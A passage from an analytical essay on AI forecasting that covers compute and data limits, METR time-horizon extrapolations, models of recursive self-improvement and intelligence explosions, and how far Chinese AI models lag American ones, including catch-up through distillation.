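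Money could limit scaling before electricity does. Spending that grows by 77 percent a year can't by itself pay for compute that grows fivefold. Cheaper computing, longer training runs or a bigger share of the budget for the largest model must make up the difference, and the last two can't keep increasing for long. Investors may also want returns on one round of data centres before they finance the next, particularly if businesses adopt AI slowly. OpenAI's projections, which Whitfill and colleagues converted from dollars into compute, show growth continuing at about the past rate until roughly 2028 and then slowing.

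Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his series on AI and compute. Ord's prediction and Epoch AI's 2024 study could both be right, because the study estimated a ceiling. His date also fits the arithmetic above if reinforcement learning reaches its maximum share of compute around then. But 2027 looks slightly early for a slowdown in compute itself, given OpenAI's projections and the data centres already under construction.

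Data once looked like the nearest limit on scaling. The amount of text used to train frontier models grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, and by late 2024 developers were using most of the high-quality text on the internet. Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage, but only for tasks whose answers can be checked. For instance, an AI assistant that has learned to file American tax returns may do badly with European ones. Developers hope to overcome this with systems that keep learning while people use them and with simulated worlds such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, but no one has yet shown that either works at the necessary scale.

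Better algorithms could compensate for slower growth in other inputs, but researchers need compute for the experiments that produce them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some new methods only work, or only become visible, in larger models. If he is right, a company that stopped enlarging its training runs would also find fewer algorithmic improvements.

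The most recent inside view comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

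### METR's time horizons

Extrapolating AI ability requires a scale that doesn't run out once AI gets every question right. METR measures ability in human working time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve has this form:

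P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter and is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if k is 1.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another and is not always even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

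*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the horizon of o3, a leading OpenAI model of the time, at about 110 minutes. The horizon has since doubled about every four months. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

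METR published a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The accompanying paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, notes in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

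The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, implies a similar pace. Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so the two growth rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured.

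The doubling times also have a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may have come from models passing through this easy range. That can't explain the growth since 2025, because the leading models were already beyond the range by then.

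### When would AI complete month-long tasks?

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the number of doublings needed is:

log2(167 / 16) = 3.4

If the horizon doubles every four months, AI reaches month-long tasks in spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, AI gets there in early 2028, and if it doubles every twelve months, in summer 2029. If we start from a horizon of one 40-hour work week in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the earliest date stays in spring 2027 and the other two move to late 2027 and autumn 2028.

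These are dates at which AI would complete half of the month-long tasks in a collection of mainly software work with clear instructions and a clear test of success, not forecasts of AGI. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the work might need much less than a month. Most jobs also require people to deal with colleagues and decide what is worth doing, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

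Using records from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80 percent success on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Insiders' better knowledge of their own projects might account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's figures show faster progress at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23 percent of tasks that take two to four hours, and by October they completed 35 percent of those that take four to eight, so the length of task they could finish at a given low success rate more than doubled. Agents' ability to finish long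 tasks some of the time may be improving faster than their ability to finish short ones reliably. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and may have changed their choices as the agents improved, so neither trend cleanly measures the agents' progress.

### Is the present approach enough?

Some researchers think that no amount of scaling will turn current systems into AGI. In a September 2026 article in Alliancy, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly on text does not acquire a working model of the physical world and so cannot plan as people and animals do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic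 reasoning.

Their record of predicting near-term progress is poor. Both expected plateaus that did not come, and Marcus was among those who saw the underwhelming launch of GPT-5 in 2025 as a sign that AI progress was stalling. Sceptics collected many examples of AI failures that year, such as not noticing a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo, but many of these are a weak guide to models released since.

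METR's November update gives them better evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result. It is hard to apply to decisions like choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. OpenAI's researchers mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said an AI agent had suggested important ones.

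The disagreement depends on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. If it carries over well, more scaling will eventually produce good research managers as well as good programmers. If it doesn't, benchmark scores can keep doubling at the same rate without leading to AGI. The evidence so far suggests that it carries over only partly, so extrapolating directly from benchmark scores to AGI is risky.

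Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about current systems, AGI could still come soon. Companies constantly change their methods, and reasoning models, for example, date only from 2024. A missing idea might take two years or twenty to find, and the growth of data centres is little help in predicting how long.

### What if compute growth halved?

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic gain A. The data suggest a power law:

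Y = constant × (A × C)^g

They also assume that the growth of A depends on compute for experiments, so that each percentage point of compute growth brings r points of algorithmic growth. Putting the two together gives:

growth of Y = g × (1 + r) × growth of compute

With g at about 0.45 and r at about 0.95, the multiplier is close to 0.9, so the horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves, and the doubling time becomes twice as long. If research staff is treated as a separate input that continues to grow, horizon growth still falls by about 45 percent.

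Under OpenAI's projected slowdown, the model predicts that AI will reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than it otherwise would. Those dates are based on the old seven-month doubling time and are now too late, but a slowdown would still delay the most distant milestones most. To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results well, although they levelled off slightly at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer than the model predicts.

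The table applies the same rule to the forecasts in the previous section, on the assumption that each forecast depends entirely on progress proportional to compute growth. A forecast year is treated as the middle of that year.

| Forecast | As made | Growth halves from 2027 | Growth halves from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, most extrapolations | Second half of 2027 | Mid-2028 | No change |
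| Demis Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | About 2030 or 2032 | About 2029 or 2031 |
| Metaculus median, late 2024 | 2031 | About 2036 | About 2035 |

Adjusting the expert medians of 2042 and later in this way would make no sense, because anyone who gives a date in the 2050s has presumably already allowed for a slowdown. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase by a factor of about a billion trillion in thirty years, which nobody expects.

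The table may overstate the delays, especially for the earliest dates. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research without more compute. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and attributes most of it to help from AI. Davidson infers that compute is not yet the strict bottleneck that some economists expected, though he thinks it could become one later. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR had better access, but most of its evidence is secret, so the proportional model remains a reasonable guide for the years after 2028 but a doubtful one for 2027.

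The near-term argument depends on AGI arriving by the end of 2031. If compute growth halved from the start of 2028 and progress slowed in proportion, the four years from 2028 to 2031 would bring only two years' worth of progress. The chance of AGI by the end of 2031 would then fall from about 45 percent to about one in three, the figure given earlier for arrival before 2030. The true drop would be a little different, since the 45 percent already allows for some risk of a slowdown. With the other four steps at 70 percent each, the chance that the whole argument holds would fall from 11 percent to about 8 percent.

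## Would AI that does AI research widen the leader's advantage?

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much AI improves in six months. If capability doubles every four months, a leader six months ahead has a 2.8-fold advantage. If it doubles every month, the advantage is 64-fold, although the rival still needs only six months to reach the leader's present position. The formula is:

gap = 2^(lead / doubling time)

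| Capability doubles every | Gap with a six-month lead | Gap with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 8-fold |

Much of the near-term argument therefore depends on its second step, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Frontier companies are probably only months apart, so a leader needs very fast progress to get far ahead in capability.

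A "64-fold gap" is easiest to picture as a gap in software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given number of chips. The leader would get as much work from 1,000 chips as its rival gets from 64,000. A rival could make up for a 2.8-fold gap by using nearly three times as many chips, but few could get 64 times as many. However, more work doesn't necessarily mean more intelligent work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth in efficiency alone would be a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

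### How the feedback loop works

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. AI companies often call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the loop won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. One more doubling of efficiency then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, but AI does that research twice as fast:

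time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, each later doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, and the sixth takes about four months. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, and the sixth takes about 53 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, even though AI does all the research in both cases.

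If a rival follows the same path six months later, the leader's software is at first about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. By the end of the sixth doubling, that ratio has risen to 2.8 with r at 1.5, or fallen below 1.1 with r at 0.7. The lead is still six months in both cases, and would grow only if the leader had some further advantage, such as more chips. With twice as many chips, the leader would complete each doubling in half the time.

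### The need for experiments

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. Researchers have to test a new training method, often on thousands of chips, so a million AI researchers who share one data centre may spend most of their time waiting to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent.

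We can include this limit by assuming that doubling the amount of AI labour multiplies the speed of research by 2^s instead of 2, where s is between 0 and 1. Progress then accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. If r is 1.5 and s is 0.5, the product is 0.75, so progress slows instead of accelerating explosively, because experiments cannot keep up. The sixth doubling then takes about 21 months instead of four.

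Nobody has a good estimate of s. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute. Efficient algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need, which would loosen the limit. But if some methods work only in larger models, a possibility Davidson raised, the feedback loop would favour whoever has the most chips, and a clever rival with few chips would gain much less from automated research.

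### Evidence from inside the companies

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from companies that sell AI and choose what to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their value.

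In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how long work would have taken without a tool, and Anthropic had no control group.

Even if the fourfold figure is correct, AI progress would speed up by less than four times. If coding is half of all research work and AI makes it ten times faster, the other half still takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 55 percent of the original time, which makes it only 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where people can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it.

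In September, Anthropic published an automation index, which rates how much of its research AI carries out. The share of work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Yet in the system card, or safety document, for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled, which suggests that the situation may have changed within weeks, unless Anthropic and METR used different measures or METR is wrong.

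OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own count, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all day on a failed approach still adds a workday to the total.

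OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at real tasks, counting only those whose outcome the classifier could determine. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have a more fully automated researcher by March 2028.

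### Can AI choose what to research?

AI is already very strong when someone else sets the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make the code run faster. In May 2025, its best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

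Anthropic also gave Claude agents a more open-ended project, which was to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring system. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

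The ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing is often called research taste. Anthropic tested Claude's on 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It favored the best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The 64 percent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it also relies on Claude as the judge.

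Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research without good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for the next few years. But if people still have to choose the research directions, their time will eventually become the bottleneck, and progress can't keep accelerating.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

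Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with numbers. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the r of the simple model. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1. The capability gain is about 6.5, estimated from data on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with compute. So AI must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for each additional point on the index.

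To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no boost to research productivity at the start and a fourfold boost at the end, the latter figure coming from Anthropic's staff survey. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, and they think even this is probably too high. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points.

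The loop therefore looked too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though only by a thin margin. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough to sustain the loop. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest gains per point could be higher.

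Measuring the pace of progress also does not establish whether AI self-improvement is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without self-amplification. The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR reported could therefore be a one-time boost from good coding agents or the start of a self-amplifying acceleration.

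### The case for an explosion and the case against

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. The faster growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research. But suppose AI and human researchers each do 100 units of research in one year, and AI's share grows tenfold the next. Total effort would rise from 200 units to about 1,100, whereas human effort alone would rise from 100 to 104.

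This argument holds even if r is not above 1, as long as AI's total work keeps growing quickly for some years after it matches that of human researchers. Much of that growth could come from new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

Tom Davidson and his colleagues model AI that can do AI research as well as a person and then needs less and less computing power, so that the same chips can run more and more AI researchers. This avoids defining or measuring intelligence. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers would presumably also work on making their successors smarter, not just more efficient.

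The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known academic critic of this reasoning. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical pieces, he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that progress stalls on the slowest part of the process, and that physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. He also thinks that such an ambitious claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that performance tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

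The history of research supports Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, since industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. But r already includes this effect, and estimates of r for AI are still near 1. His point is therefore enough to reject Good's word "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that an AI research loop would fade. His point about bottlenecks seems stronger, because experiments need chips and r × s could easily be below 1 even if r is not.

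The comparison between performance and computing power is harder to assess because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Neither scale measures how much more useful work a better AI system could do.

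Forecasters have leaned towards the sceptics. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. These figures are probably too low, given how often both groups have underestimated AI progress. They also predate most of the evidence above, and nobody has repeated the study since.

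### Which conditions matter most for a lead?

Ord's analysis focuses on how long each new AI system takes to build, which he calls the generation time, rather than on how much each one improves. Even when a model designs its successor, the successor takes time to train, and no amount of intelligence can reduce that time to zero. If the generation time is fixed, progress can be faster than exponential but cannot approach infinity at a finite date, whereas in the simple model it does so when r is above 1.

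The shorter the generation time, the more generations behind a rival with a six-month lag will be. If each generation takes three months and doubles capability, the rival is two generations behind and the leader's AI is four times as capable. If each takes one month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. Some improvements, such as better instructions for an existing model, take seconds to test, but Ord expects these to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. He suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, which would give rivals and regulators some warning that a short lead was becoming more valuable.

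An intelligence explosion could matter even if the acceleration eventually stopped. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress. Capability that now doubles every four months would double every 12 days, and a six-month lead would amount to 15 doublings, or a roughly 33,000-fold advantage in capability.

He expects progress to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and then level off. Limits in chips, training data or the current type of algorithm might cause this well before progress reaches any ultimate limit on intelligence. The leader would be furthest ahead during the fast phase. If both sides then faced the same ceiling, the rival would reach it about six months later and the gap would close. The leader would therefore have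 limited time to turn its advantage into something more lasting.

The improvement must also be broad. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve much faster at tasks with checkable answers, such as speeding up code, while its ability in messier work grows at the usual pace. A state could then be 64-fold ahead in optimising code but only slightly ahead in planning a military campaign. They also expect "growth spurts" that end when an easy kind of improvement runs out. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed.

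The leader must also be willing to run the loop at full speed. OpenAI says it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59 percent within a week, though researchers moved most of the lost work to other models. If capability doubled every month, a two-month safety pause would shorten a six-month lead to four months and shrink the capability gap from 64-fold to 16-fold.

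If AGI arrives by 2031, it will be able to do most of the cognitive work that AI researchers now do, so research will very probably speed up. The 70 percent assumed earlier for the second step of the near-term argument still seems reasonable if the step means a several-fold speed-up that lasts a year or two, and the whole argument then has about an 11 percent chance of holding. If the step instead means an acceleration that sustains itself until AI is far beyond the best humans, about one in three is more defensible, because r is so close to 1 and experiments need scarce chips. That lowers the chance that the whole argument holds to about 5 percent.

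## How far behind are rivals, and how do they catch up?

Recent measurements put the best Chinese AI models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. China is the closest rival to the United States in AI, so most attempts to measure a national lead compare the two. Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power, mainly because following takes less of it than going first.

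### How large is the American lead?

To measure the American lead in months, researchers find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Using this index, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

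Many measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a rough guide to how far behind China is.

Governments run their own tests, often of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated attacks on company networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models' results with those of older closed models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the same kind of comparison across a wider range of skills. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when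 the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the newest figures, including one from a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
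| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

By July, the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI had measured for most of 2025. UK AISI warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that American models made in April.

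Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, can support opposite conclusions about how far behind rivals are. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), it practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models in hacking. In a simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 software vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while they did on about 20. Both findings could be right, since a model can be good at everyday programming and much weaker at the hardest tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic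 rich, which DeepSeek's famous R1 model never could.

The reports from this autumn conflict too. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models. The leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

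### Why the measurements can mislead

Percentages are a poor way to describe the gap between the United States and China. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's yearly *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The Next Web (2026) reports ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's model and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, from ByteDance. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

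But the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent although no model had changed. Only the difference in points has a meaning:

P(voter prefers the American model) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56 percent

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Arena voters prefer GPT-5 to its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56 percent of the time, even though the mini version does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Two models can therefore be close on Arena but far apart in ability.

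Benchmarks also stop separating models once most models get nearly everything right. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. But on an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on this test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

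Developers can tune a model to published tests, deliberately or not, and the problem seems widespread. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because the testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform worse than the originals.

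A follower that is four months behind will not necessarily reach the leader's present level in four months. By Epoch AI's figures, the gap measured in May was also 8 points on its index, which would take about seven months to gain at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because the frontier rises in jumps.

Measuring the lag by release dates adds another error. If American companies hold finished models back for three months and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one, a measured lag of six months is really eight. But open-weight models are not always China's best, so figures based on them can overstate the lag. In March, according to Stanford HAI, the best open-weight model was 3.3 percent behind the leader on Arena, while ByteDance's closed model was 2.7 percent behind.

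Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese models partly make up for this by being cheap. El Financiero reports that when Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, China's Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. Even if those prices were proportional to the computing power used, the United States could do about four times as much of this work. One of OpenAI's cheaper models did the job for $4.35, so American companies can also compete on price.

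### How followers catch up

With so much less computing power, Chinese companies should be further behind than they are. Earlier figures put the growth of effective compute at about 14-fold a year. If both countries knew the same algorithms and a 16-fold difference in compute were all that separated them, China would be about 13 months behind:

lag = log(16) / log(14) = 1.05 years

The measured lag is about half that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. My calculation is crude, since the 16-fold figure covers whole countries rather than individual companies, but both estimates suggest that following closely shortens the lag by roughly half a year.

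The most valuable method is probably training on a rival's outputs, often loosely called distillation. A company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, while several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to it. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and that 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of a model's reasoning ability.

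Distillation seems to transfer narrow skills better than broad knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics benchmark and 71.5 percent on hard science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent, while one with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several times over but doesn't eliminate it.

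Training on a rival's model outputs is also the easiest catch-up method to block, because it ends when outsiders can't use the model. Partial restrictions help too. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is dealing with the consequences. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies delayed each release by another six months, Chinese companies would have six months less new material to learn from.

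Published research helped create the AI industry, since Google described the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in an open paper. A leader can stop publishing immediately and still read what its rivals publish. That would currently favour a secretive leader, because American companies can study the open models and papers of companies such as DeepSeek without sharing their own.

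Independent discovery is much harder to stop. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it despite limited public information. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI showed its first one in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as OpenAI's model, though its figure for OpenAI's model is speculative.

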